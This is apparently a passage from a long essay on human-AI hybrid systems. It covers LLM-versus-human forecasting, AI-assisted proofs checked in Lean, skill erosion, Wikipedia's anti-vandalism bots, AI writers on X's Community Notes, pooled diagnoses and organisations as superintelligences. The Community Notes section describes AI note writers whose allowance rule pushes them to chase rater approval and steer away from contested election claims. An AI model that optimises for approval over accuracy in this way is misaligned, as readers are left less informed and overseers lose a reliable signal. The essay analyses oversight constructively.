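Chess has fixed rules and complete information, so it could be a special case. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested a much messier task, predicting which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The campaigns were still open, so neither people nor models could have known the outcomes. People and models worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of ventures twice, and 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 on paper, without any technology, while being filmed.

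| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. A standard formula shows why. If two forecasts have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and r₁₂ with each other, then their plain average has a correlation of roughly

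(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂).

The correlations between the investors and the top models reached about 0.58. With r₁₂ at 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, the figure in the study. For the average to beat Gemini, r₁₂ would have had to be below about 0.29. Giving the investor less weight would not have helped much, because at 0.58 even the ideal weighting leaves the correlation at 0.74. The best investor did better than chance, but Gemini's ranking already contained nearly everything useful in the investor's.

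Thirty ventures is a small sample, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The managers also look much better on another measure. The five ventures they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, about level with the better models' picks, while the best investor's five raised only 50%. But this measure depends heavily on one venture, which raised about two-fifths of the top five's money.

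The human forecasters also could not meet the founders, which might have given them information missing from the 500-word summaries. Csaszar and colleagues combined the human and model forecasts after they were made, so the result does not rule out gains from people and models working together. But it suggests that adding a human opinion to a stronger model's forecast is likely to make the forecast worse when both have the same information.

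### Mathematics

Mathematicians have recently begun to state in their papers what AI did. In a November 2026 paper on minimum spanning trees (the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited AI with the main ideas. Their own part was to verify and clarify those ideas.

*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related network problem, describes a similar division of work. Claude Opus 5.5 found an initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is. The human authors simplified both, replaced one component of the algorithm, and wrote the paper. People did more in *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), which concerns how many separate spanning trees fit inside one network. The authors already had a proof for nearly all of the k trees they wanted. GPT-6 Astra suggested that all k were possible and offered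 an approach. The authors then built a proof with a substantially different structure.

The most famous recent case also began with a person leading. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In a letter reprinted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge recalls combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogous setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

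These are the participants' own accounts, and nobody reran the work without the people to see whether the AI would have reached the same results alone. One similarity to the chess record is that people now spend less of their effort finding the decisive step and more of it choosing directions and dealing with what the machine produces.

Machines now do part of the checking as well. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. No person could have checked it line by line. It is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by running several proof-checking programs.

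People can still catch errors that such programs miss. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a written paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the paper and the Lean proof did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The team therefore corrected a false belief about which argument the computer had verified, without overturning the result. Lean checks that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it is the proof in the paper.

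This is a different kind of accuracy. The endoscopists who outperformed both their AI tool and their own unaided work are still the better example of more accurate forecasting or diagnosis.

### What happens to people's skills

Someone who checks an AI's work needs some skill of their own, and using the AI may erode it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments on this with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others had no help. The AI already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension.

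| Final three problems, without AI | Solved: earlier AI use | Solved: no AI | Skipped: earlier AI use | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, experiment 3 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

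It is also possible that many of the people with AI missed a chance to improve rather than lost a skill they had. The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many of those with AI had not really practised. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish cause, but the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

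The participants had nothing to lose by skipping. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over years. Evidence from working life is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists. After their clinics introduced AI, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures did not clearly decline. Classroom studies also found that calculators improved pupils' skills, which is a reason for caution about the general claim that tools weaken the skills of people who use them.

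The review's evidence from aviation matters more for steering, because it concerns the skills a person needs to step in when a machine goes wrong. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

### Staying in the loop without improving the answer

Whether a person can still correct an AI system is a separate question from which of them is better at the task. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction by placing pairs of people and AI along three dimensions: how complex the AI is, how much it and the person exchange, and how much feedback control the person keeps. With a robot vacuum cleaner, the AI is simple, the two exchange little, and the person stays in charge. At the other extreme are "integrated" hybrids, in which a complex AI and a person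 exchange so much that perception and decisions are spread across both.

An integrated hybrid is "regulated" if the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the pair does, and "dysregulated" if that ability has weakened. Close coupling speeds up feedback in both cases, so corrections take effect quickly in a regulated hybrid, while mistakes and dependence become self-reinforcing in a dysregulated one, as when an isolated person grows attached to a chatbot that keeps encouraging their delusions. Solé and colleagues stress that this can happen to highly capable people.

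Their scheme is conceptual and has no measured thresholds, so a hospital can't use it to determine when its doctors have crossed from one side to the other. But it explains why accuracy is a poor measure of control. The participants who copied GPT-5's answers got excellent results while they had access to it, even though they were not regulating anything. Alpöge could not keep up with Claude towards the end, but the proof still had to pass a check that did not depend on trusting Claude.

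A person who adds no accuracy may therefore still have work to do, some of which takes little skill at the task itself. A correspondence player decides whether a draw is good enough. An investor using Gemini's ranking has to decide whether money raised is the right target, since a campaign can raise a lot of money for a product that never ships. Csaszar and colleagues think that in settings like theirs, the most valuable human work is framing the question and assembling the information before the forecast, and acting on the result afterwards. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise thinks that human scientists are still better at identifying important questions rather than merely tractable ones.

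Checking is less secure, because it depends on having a test that the person can carry out or trust. Lean provides one for proofs, but a venture forecast has no comparable test, so the investor has to wait for the outcome. Computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo is helping to organise an independent review of claims by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models disproved a hypothesis he co-proposed. He expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further", as he put it in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

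Someone also has to answer for the result. *Flows in High Degree Places* presents theorems that Claude largely discovered, but its human authors take full responsibility for them. They can reasonably do so because they verified the proofs and could have withheld the paper. A manager who signs off on forecasts without being able to test or refuse them would take the blame without having any control.

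## How are large groups of people and machines put to work?

Large hybrid systems spread the jobs of checking a machine's work and answering for it over many people and programs. The results depend a good deal on the procedure for combining their contributions. Wikipedia, the fact-checking system on the social network X, a method of pooling medical diagnoses, and product teams at Procter & Gamble divide and combine the work in quite different ways.

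### Wikipedia's defence against vandalism

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the change usually goes live immediately. Nobody can check every edit before readers see it, so volunteers and programs look for the bad ones afterwards. Vandalism covers everything from an obscenity in a footballer's biography to a deliberate small error in a date. The volunteers set the goal themselves, by debating and writing the site's policies. On the English edition, an edit can meet five kinds of check:

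1. Before saving the edit, the software compares it with filters that experienced volunteers have written. A filter might stop a new account from blanking a whole page.
2. A bot called ClueBot NG gives the edit a score, using a neural network that learned from past edits that people had labelled. If the score passes a threshold, the bot restores the previous version, usually within seconds, and leaves the editor a warning.
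3. Other models, which belong to the charity that hosts Wikipedia, estimate how likely each remaining edit is to be harmful. Volunteers known as patrollers use these estimates to decide what to look at first, and they can undo an edit with one click.
4. Editors who follow a particular article look over its changes. They catch errors that take some knowledge of the subject to notice, such as the wrong date.
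5. If an account keeps vandalising, a patroller or a bot reports it to the administrators, volunteers with extra powers, who can block it.

The bot's operators choose its threshold, which sets the balance between missing vandalism and reverting good edits. By their estimate, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism if they let it wrongly revert 0.25% of good edits, and about 40% if they allow only 0.1%. They moved to the stricter setting, which leaves more than half of the vandalism to people. This seems sensible, because people can still catch what the bot misses, while a newcomer whom the bot wrongly accuses may leave. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so anyone can restore a good edit, and the bot's warning includes a link for reporting mistakes.

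An operator needs permission to run a bot like this. The operator describes the task in a public request, and a group of volunteers experienced with bots discusses it, usually asks for a short trial, and checks the trial edits. Approval covers only that task. The operator is still responsible for what the bot does, and an administrator can block it if it malfunctions.

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), by R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, treats the breakdowns as natural experiments. Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to remove, but people and other tools eventually removed them.

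The same defences also did harm, which took longer to notice because patrollers could see the bad edits they had removed but not the good editors they had lost. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues linked strict quality control, including the software that helps patrollers reject edits, to a fall in the number of newcomers who stayed.

Bots can also undo one another's work. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, cite long-running interactions among Wikipedia's bots as an example of persistent conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined such cases and found that most were routine maintenance, such as one bot updating a link that another had added years earlier.

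In March 2026 English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using large language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit their own text or translate from other language editions. Bots there may still remove people's text without a person approving each removal. X, by contrast, lets language models write Community Notes and has human raters decide which notes are shown.

### Community Notes on X

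Community Notes adds short corrections to misleading posts on X. Twitter, as X was then called, started it in 2021 as Birdwatch. The company set the goal of showing notes that inform readers and that people with different viewpoints find helpful. A volunteer writes a note with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A scoring program uses the ratings to determine whether everyone sees the note under the post. According to X's help page, its staff cannot edit notes, and the author of a post can request another review.

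At first a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters, so a large enough group with one political leaning could get its own notes shown. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which gives a note a high score only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. The program codes a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

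predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program is given only the ratings, not the raters' politics. It looks for the values that bring its predictions closest to those ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. In practice, negative viewpoints correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. The program also penalizes large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on a note's helpfulness as on its viewpoint, so a note gets little credit for being helpful if a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked it. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. In between, it needs more ratings.

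Suppose three notes each have ten ratings. The general level is 0.2, no rater is unusually lenient, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, and right-leaning raters have +1. With the penalties from 2022, the scores come out as follows:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Share helpful | Helpfulness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
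| A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.59 | Shown |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.29 | Needs more ratings |
| C | 10 of 10 | None rated it | 100% | 0.13 | Needs more ratings |

Notes A and B are equally popular, but viewpoint explains B's ratings almost perfectly. If B has a viewpoint of −0.5, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.29 + 0.5 = 0.99 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.29 − 0.5 = −0.01 for right-leaning ones. Note C might be excellent, but its ratings can't establish that because nobody on the right has rated it. Its ratings are 0.8 above the general level, and the program's best fit attributes five-sixths of that gap to viewpoint and one-sixth to helpfulness. Under the old 84% rule, readers would have seen only C of the three notes.

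The real program estimates all these values together. The 2022 version also excluded raters whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time. X publishes the code and the data. A note can stop being shown if later ratings lower its score.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the notes in surveys. People who saw notes that the new method selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the old rule's notes. The 41% is probably too high, because the company used that survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best has usually had some luck. In a later survey with different notes, the reduction was 26%. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

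The new rule may also have changed how the volunteers behave. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps afterwards (a score for this fell from 0.74 to 0.65), even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The pattern held among people who were active in both periods. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at Twitter in 2022 could be responsible. Ten independent evaluators also rated the later notes more helpful on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

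Requiring agreement across viewpoints leaves many notes unseen, especially on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes using data on political viewpoints in 13 countries. The algorithm selected notes with support from both sides, so it systematically left polarising posts without notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts falsely claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes had included none for the conservative candidate. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes how dozens of people wrote corrections, none of which got enough agreement to appear.

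### AI note writers

In September 2025 X began to let AI writers, which are programs run by outside developers or by X itself, submit Community Notes, though human raters still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the people who run the system at X, describes the rules. A new AI writer first has to submit 50 notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abusive language and opinion. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that people rate helpful minus the number they rate unhelpful, divided by the number with enough ratings to judge. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

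Within a year, AI was writing many of the notes. It produced 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote just over half of the notes that readers saw, the news site Indicator reported. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the first year of AI writers. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a visible note had no human note at all, while 30% had no AI note, so people and programs were partly covering different posts.

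Raters accepted 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes in the R Street Institute's data, but AI writers and people choose different posts. To compare them more fairly, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100, and raters on the left and right also preferred them on average. However, 13% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes. X let AI writers see a post only after users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

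The AI's typical mistake was to correct something that needed no correction. Critical raters marked 37% of AI notes as unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally, compared with 26% of human notes. It is fairly natural, then, for programs to research and draft notes while people judge whether a correction is needed.

Mixing the two roles has worked less well so far. Since February 2026, X has also used an AI to draft notes that volunteers rate and suggest changes to. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Human suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But the collaborative notes appeared publicly less often than notes by people alone or AI alone, partly because too few volunteers took part. Joint drafting may not be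 the cause of this lower rate, because the collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, and these may be harder cases.

The volunteers' attention is now the scarce resource, and X's program rations it. The program uses models trained on past ratings to predict which posts are likely to get a successful note and to discard weak drafts. It then checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. As a result, it wrote 41% of proposed notes in June but used only 22% of the ratings.

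This makes the raters' approval the target, and approval is not quite the same as accuracy. DiResta, who researches online rumours, built an AI writer to correct false claims about the US midterm elections. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she recounts that well-sourced notes on heated subjects often failed, and that failures reduce a writer's allowance. Her bot also began to write about health, and its notes on harmless subjects such as body odour did well. The allowance rule pushes writers to correct fewer claims about elections, even if no one at X decided that it should.

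Human raters still have the final say on each note, but they have much less influence over which notes they are given to rate. X designs the scoring program, sets the allowances, and operates the writer that produces most of the visible notes.

### Pooling medical diagnoses

Doctors' opinions are harder to combine than those of raters on X, because a rater chooses among three answers while a doctor may have to choose among thousands of possible diagnoses. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine diagnoses automatically. The researchers took 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases with known answers. The doctors had given 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and five large language models then diagnosed the same cases.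 The researchers set the goal of getting the known diagnosis as high on the combined list as possible.

Each doctor and each model worked alone to produce a ranked list of diagnoses. Software matched these to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same diagnosis. It then gave each diagnosis points for its place on each list and added them up. In simplified form, first place earns one point, second place half a point, and third place a third of a point.

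Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. Another lists heart failure first and a clot second, and a model lists a clot first. If a first place earns one point and a second place earns half a point, the clot gets two points, while pneumonia and heart failure get one each. The group's answer is a clot, although neither doctor ranked it first.

Groups that mixed doctors and models made more accurate diagnoses than single doctors, single models, or groups of only one kind. The models did better than the doctors on average, and groups of models outperformed about 85% of the doctors, but adding doctors still helped because doctors and models made different errors. When the models missed the right diagnosis, doctors often had it on their lists. Having thousands of possible answers probably helps too, because points for wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses,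 while points for the right one add up.

The doctors' lists evidently contained useful information that the models in Zöller and colleagues' study, which date from about 2024, lacked. In Csaszar and colleagues' study, by contrast, the investor's ranking made Gemini's forecast worse. Today's models are much stronger, so adding doctors may now help less.

The method cannot detect on its own when the whole group is wrong, so a hospital would still need tests or follow-up to catch a shared error. Written cases also leave out much of the work, since someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to write down.

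### Product teams at Procter & Gamble

Colleagues in a company usually talk a problem through instead of submitting separate answers. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied this with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The participants spent a day developing proposals for real product problems from the company's business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 model. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one commercial specialist. Expert judges then scored the proposals.

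| Condition | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI |
|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. People with AI also worked faster, taking about 16% less time alone and 13% less in pairs. Once AI was available, a second person added almost nothing to average quality. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, which may matter more than the average to a company looking for one excellent product.

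The AI seems to have supplied some of what the missing colleague would have known. Research staff working alone without it tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. Both groups wrote more balanced proposals when they used the AI. This is useful to someone working alone, but it could also make a company's specialists think more alike and so miss the same things.

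The experiment shows augmentation but can't show synergy, because no condition had the AI working alone. The judges also scored written proposals rather than products on sale. Participants had no fixed rule for combining their ideas with the AI's, so each person or pair decided which suggestions to keep. Any check on those choices came later, from the judges; in ordinary business it would come from managers and customers.

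### Design choices that carry over

Combining judgements works better when people form them separately first. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence that once people can see each other's answers, their opinions converge, the group's error grows, and they become overconfident. The doctors and models in the diagnosis study never saw each other's lists. Community Notes partly protects independence. Raters can read competing notes on the same post, but in the 2022 design only ratings made before a note received its label counted towards a rater's record, so nobody could build a good record by copying the label. The Procter & Gamble participants had no stage for forming ideas separately, but a company could easily add one by having each person write down ideas before opening the AI.

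A clear division of tasks also makes mistakes easier to trace. If ClueBot NG removes a good edit, its operators can adjust the threshold, and if raters keep marking AI notes as unnecessary, the developer knows which step to fix. When a person and an AI have written a proposal together over several hours, it is much harder to tell which of them is responsible for a bad idea.

Someone also has to choose the rule for combining contributions. That choice is a form of steering, because whoever makes it can change what millions of people read without writing or rating any notes. With the same ratings for the three example notes, X's old rule would have shown only C, and the new one shows only A.

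A machine can safely do more before anyone checks its work if people can easily reverse its mistakes. ClueBot NG can act first because restoring an edit takes a click. Taking down a bad note is just as easy, but adding a good one late only partly helps. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. A wrong operation may be impossible to reverse, so a hospital that pools diagnoses must check the result before treating the patient.

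## Are companies and states already hybrid superintelligences?

X's allowance rule pushes AI note writers away from election claims, even if nobody at the company intended that. W. Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist and inventor, believes large organisations in general behave this way. In *Emergences* (2019), a talk and discussion, he argued that companies and nation states are already superhuman artificial intelligences of a sort, with goals of their own that differ from those of their founders, owners, employees and customers. He thought people worried too much about hypothetical AI systems and spent too little time studying these existing ones.

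### Hillis's argument

Part of the argument is hard to dispute. A large company or a state knows more than any one person, gathers information from more places, and has far more money and labour to act with. Hillis gave the example of lobbying, where a corporation can follow the details of bills in the US Congress in a way no individual can. But he allowed that organisations may be "very dumb in some other ways".

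The idea goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that its parts are alive. He called bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood", and warned that people who hand decisions to them, or to machines of metal, will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions.

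In an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Hillis pointed out that Wiener's organisations never consisted of flesh and blood alone. They depended on telephones, telegraphs, radios and tabulating machines, as today's organisations depend on computer networks and databases. He therefore described them as hybrids, networks of people held together by information technology. In his talk he added that this technology had removed a limit on size. Companies used to become less efficient as they grew, and some filled skyscrapers with people whose only job was to telephone colleagues. Better technology allowed a much larger firm to act as a single organisation, and the first two trillion-dollar companies had appeared within the previous year.

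Hillis's claim about goals is more contentious. He had already made it in 2015. *I Think, Therefore AI* says that people design governments, companies and charities to serve them, but do so imperfectly, so the organisation's goals never exactly match the designers' intentions. An emergent goal is an aim that an organisation's behaviour serves although none of its members chose it. Hillis's main example in the talk was Facebook, where groups devoted to conspiracy theories had flourished. He said that no one at the company had decided on this and that it resulted from the business model. He also cited Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that no individual can control such a system.

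The Facebook example is weaker than it looks, because an unintended effect is not necessarily a goal. For an effect to count as a goal, the organisation should tend to restore it when something gets in the way. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also dries the air in winter, but it does nothing to counteract a humidifier. Facebook's managers chose to seek users' attention, and the conspiracy groups were arguably a side effect.

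Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who took part in the discussion, had a better candidate. He said a small restaurant tries to make money and survive, while a huge chain also tries to control its surroundings, including the regulations it works under. Seeking that control looks more like a goal, since a chain that loses a vote on one bill will probably lobby against the next. But executives usually know about the lobbying and approve it, so it isn't clearly emergent. Neither example is both a goal and something nobody chose.

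Companies and states pay for most large-scale use of AI, so Hillis regarded AI as a new brain for hybrids that already exist. He described a feedback loop in which organisations that are good at gathering resources buy better computers and AI, which help them gather more. The economist Glen Weyl has extended the label to democracies, religions and cultures, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025).

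### Superagency

The political historian David Runciman makes a related argument in *The Handover* (2023), but he starts three centuries before the computer, with Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man", a machine that people build out of themselves and that is much stronger than any of them, though he did not think it was smarter. He had lived through the English Civil War and believed that groups tend to be more foolish than their members, so he wanted a state that would keep working even with a fool in charge.

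Runciman concludes that a state's superpower is its capacity to act, which he calls superagency, rather than its intelligence. A mediocre king could still send an army across Europe. Runciman also thinks modern states and companies differ from ancient ones because people can copy their design from place to place. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous although they have little else in common. After these modern states and companies appeared, economic growth took off following millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this change the "First Singularity", after futurists' term for a coming transformation by AI.

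Runciman's version is easier to defend than Hillis's because he only has to show that a state's decisions have superhuman effects, not that the state is intelligent. A state with nuclear weapons clearly meets that standard. But modern states and companies became powerful well before the computer, or even the telegraph. If information technology matters as much as Hillis believes, it must have changed organisations that were already powerful, and his clearest account of how it did so concerns ordinary employees.

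### When the software holds the policy

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days. A clerk using a paper form could still refund a customer who came back on day 31 after a hospital stay. If the shop's software blocks refunds after day 30, the clerk can't make that exception. Hillis said employees used to be able to ignore a policy that didn't make sense or wasn't kind. This is getting harder as companies write their policies into machines, and staff "literally can't solve your problem even if they want to".

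The rule hasn't changed, but fewer people can stop it from producing a bad result. Managers may also learn less about where it fails if they relied on clerks' exceptions to find out. In the discussion, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths made a related point about technology companies, which often say that they are only doing what businesses have always done, but better. He replied that doing it better may be what exposes the harm in the objective. Engineers deliberately keep machine-learning models from fitting their objective too closely, and businesses' inefficiency may have protected people in a similar way.

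The speakers disagreed about how new this is. Hillis said that the East India Company could set a policy but couldn't check that everyone followed it, whereas Google can. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered that the Company had its own information technology in the form of clerks who had all learned to write and calculate the same way, so that one could replace another anywhere. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said that Josiah Wedgwood's eighteenth-century factories were partly meant to enforce a policy, though Hillis thought they had not done it very effectively. Nobody offered figures, but a researcher could get some by counting how often staff break a rule before and after software enforces it.

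Hillis's mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't lead to his conclusion that nobody inside an organisation controls it. Software that stops a clerk from making a kind exception also stops the clerk from making a corrupt or prejudiced one. Much of the control that the clerk loses may go to managers. A manager who changes the refund rule in the software changes it in every shop by the next morning, which no director of the East India Company could have done. But managers gain control only if they understand what the software does and find out when it goes wrong.

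### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group's views need not belong to any of its members. This counters the objection to emergent goals that an organisation consists of people and their tools, so any aim it has must belong to somebody. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) begins with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if his negligence caused the injury (P) and he had a duty of care towards the victim (Q).

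| | P: caused the injury | Q: had a duty of care | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q, and rejects "P and Q". If the judges vote directly on liability, they find the defendant not liable. If they vote on P and Q separately and derive the verdict from those results, they find him liable, although two of the three think he isn't.

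When a group votes separately on three premises, it can even accept a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker thinks the protection won't work, another thinks the danger is slight, and the third can't bear the loss. If they vote on each premise, all three premises pass by two votes to one, so the group accepts the sacrifice even though every worker opposes it.

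These patterns can arise from ordinary opinions. If 60% of a large group accept P, 60% accept Q, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% will accept both.

No cleverer voting rule can remove the problem entirely. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when the questions are connected in this way:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member is consistent.
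- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' views on that question, and treats all questions alike.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group therefore has to choose between following its members on every question and being consistent. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose tend to choose consistency. Such groups also face this problem over time, even if they never vote on premises and conclusions together. Suppose a company's board votes in March to freeze prices and in June to raise wages. By September the two decisions may leave the board no choice but to cut research, even though most members oppose it.

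This helps explain why Hillis's mechanism could matter. When officials write rules for a program that decides benefit claims, they settle the premises, and the program derives the conclusion for each claimant. A clerk who could make exceptions also looked at the conclusion. Without that clerk, the system can keep issuing decisions that everyone who wrote the rules would reject.

The example shows that a group's position on a question does not always reflect its members' positions on it, so a company's behaviour does not prove that anyone inside wanted it. This result requires nothing mysterious. Pettit argues that some groups are agents in their own right, but he denies that they have a collective consciousness.

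The example does not prove that any real organisation has an emergent goal. A verdict is a single judgement, and a court that finds one defendant liable doesn't then try to find others liable. The example also doesn't show a loss of control, because the workers could vote again on the sacrifice itself. Even one worker could block it. If the worker who doubts the protection pretends to think the danger is slight, that premise fails by two votes to one. The chair has even more power, because the choice of procedure decides the result. The group's answer may also be the better one, if the danger is real and the protection works.

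### Did people lose out?

Gopnik accepted much of Hillis's picture, including that organisations can act as agents with power and goals separate from those of their members. But she pointed out that, on average, people became healthier and had fewer accidents as industrial companies and states grew. An eighteenth-century prediction that these new agents would frustrate individual goals would, on the whole, have been wrong. She saw no principle that made misaligned corporate goals inevitable.

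The physicist Seth Lloyd objected that life expectancy, nutrition and height all declined in England between 1730 and 1850, as people moved from the countryside into factories. He gave no source, and he was probably wrong about life expectancy, which the standard reconstruction from parish registers shows rising slightly over the period. But average heights did fall for some generations, and death rates in the new industrial cities were very high. Gopnik is right about the long-run average, but many people did badly for several decades.

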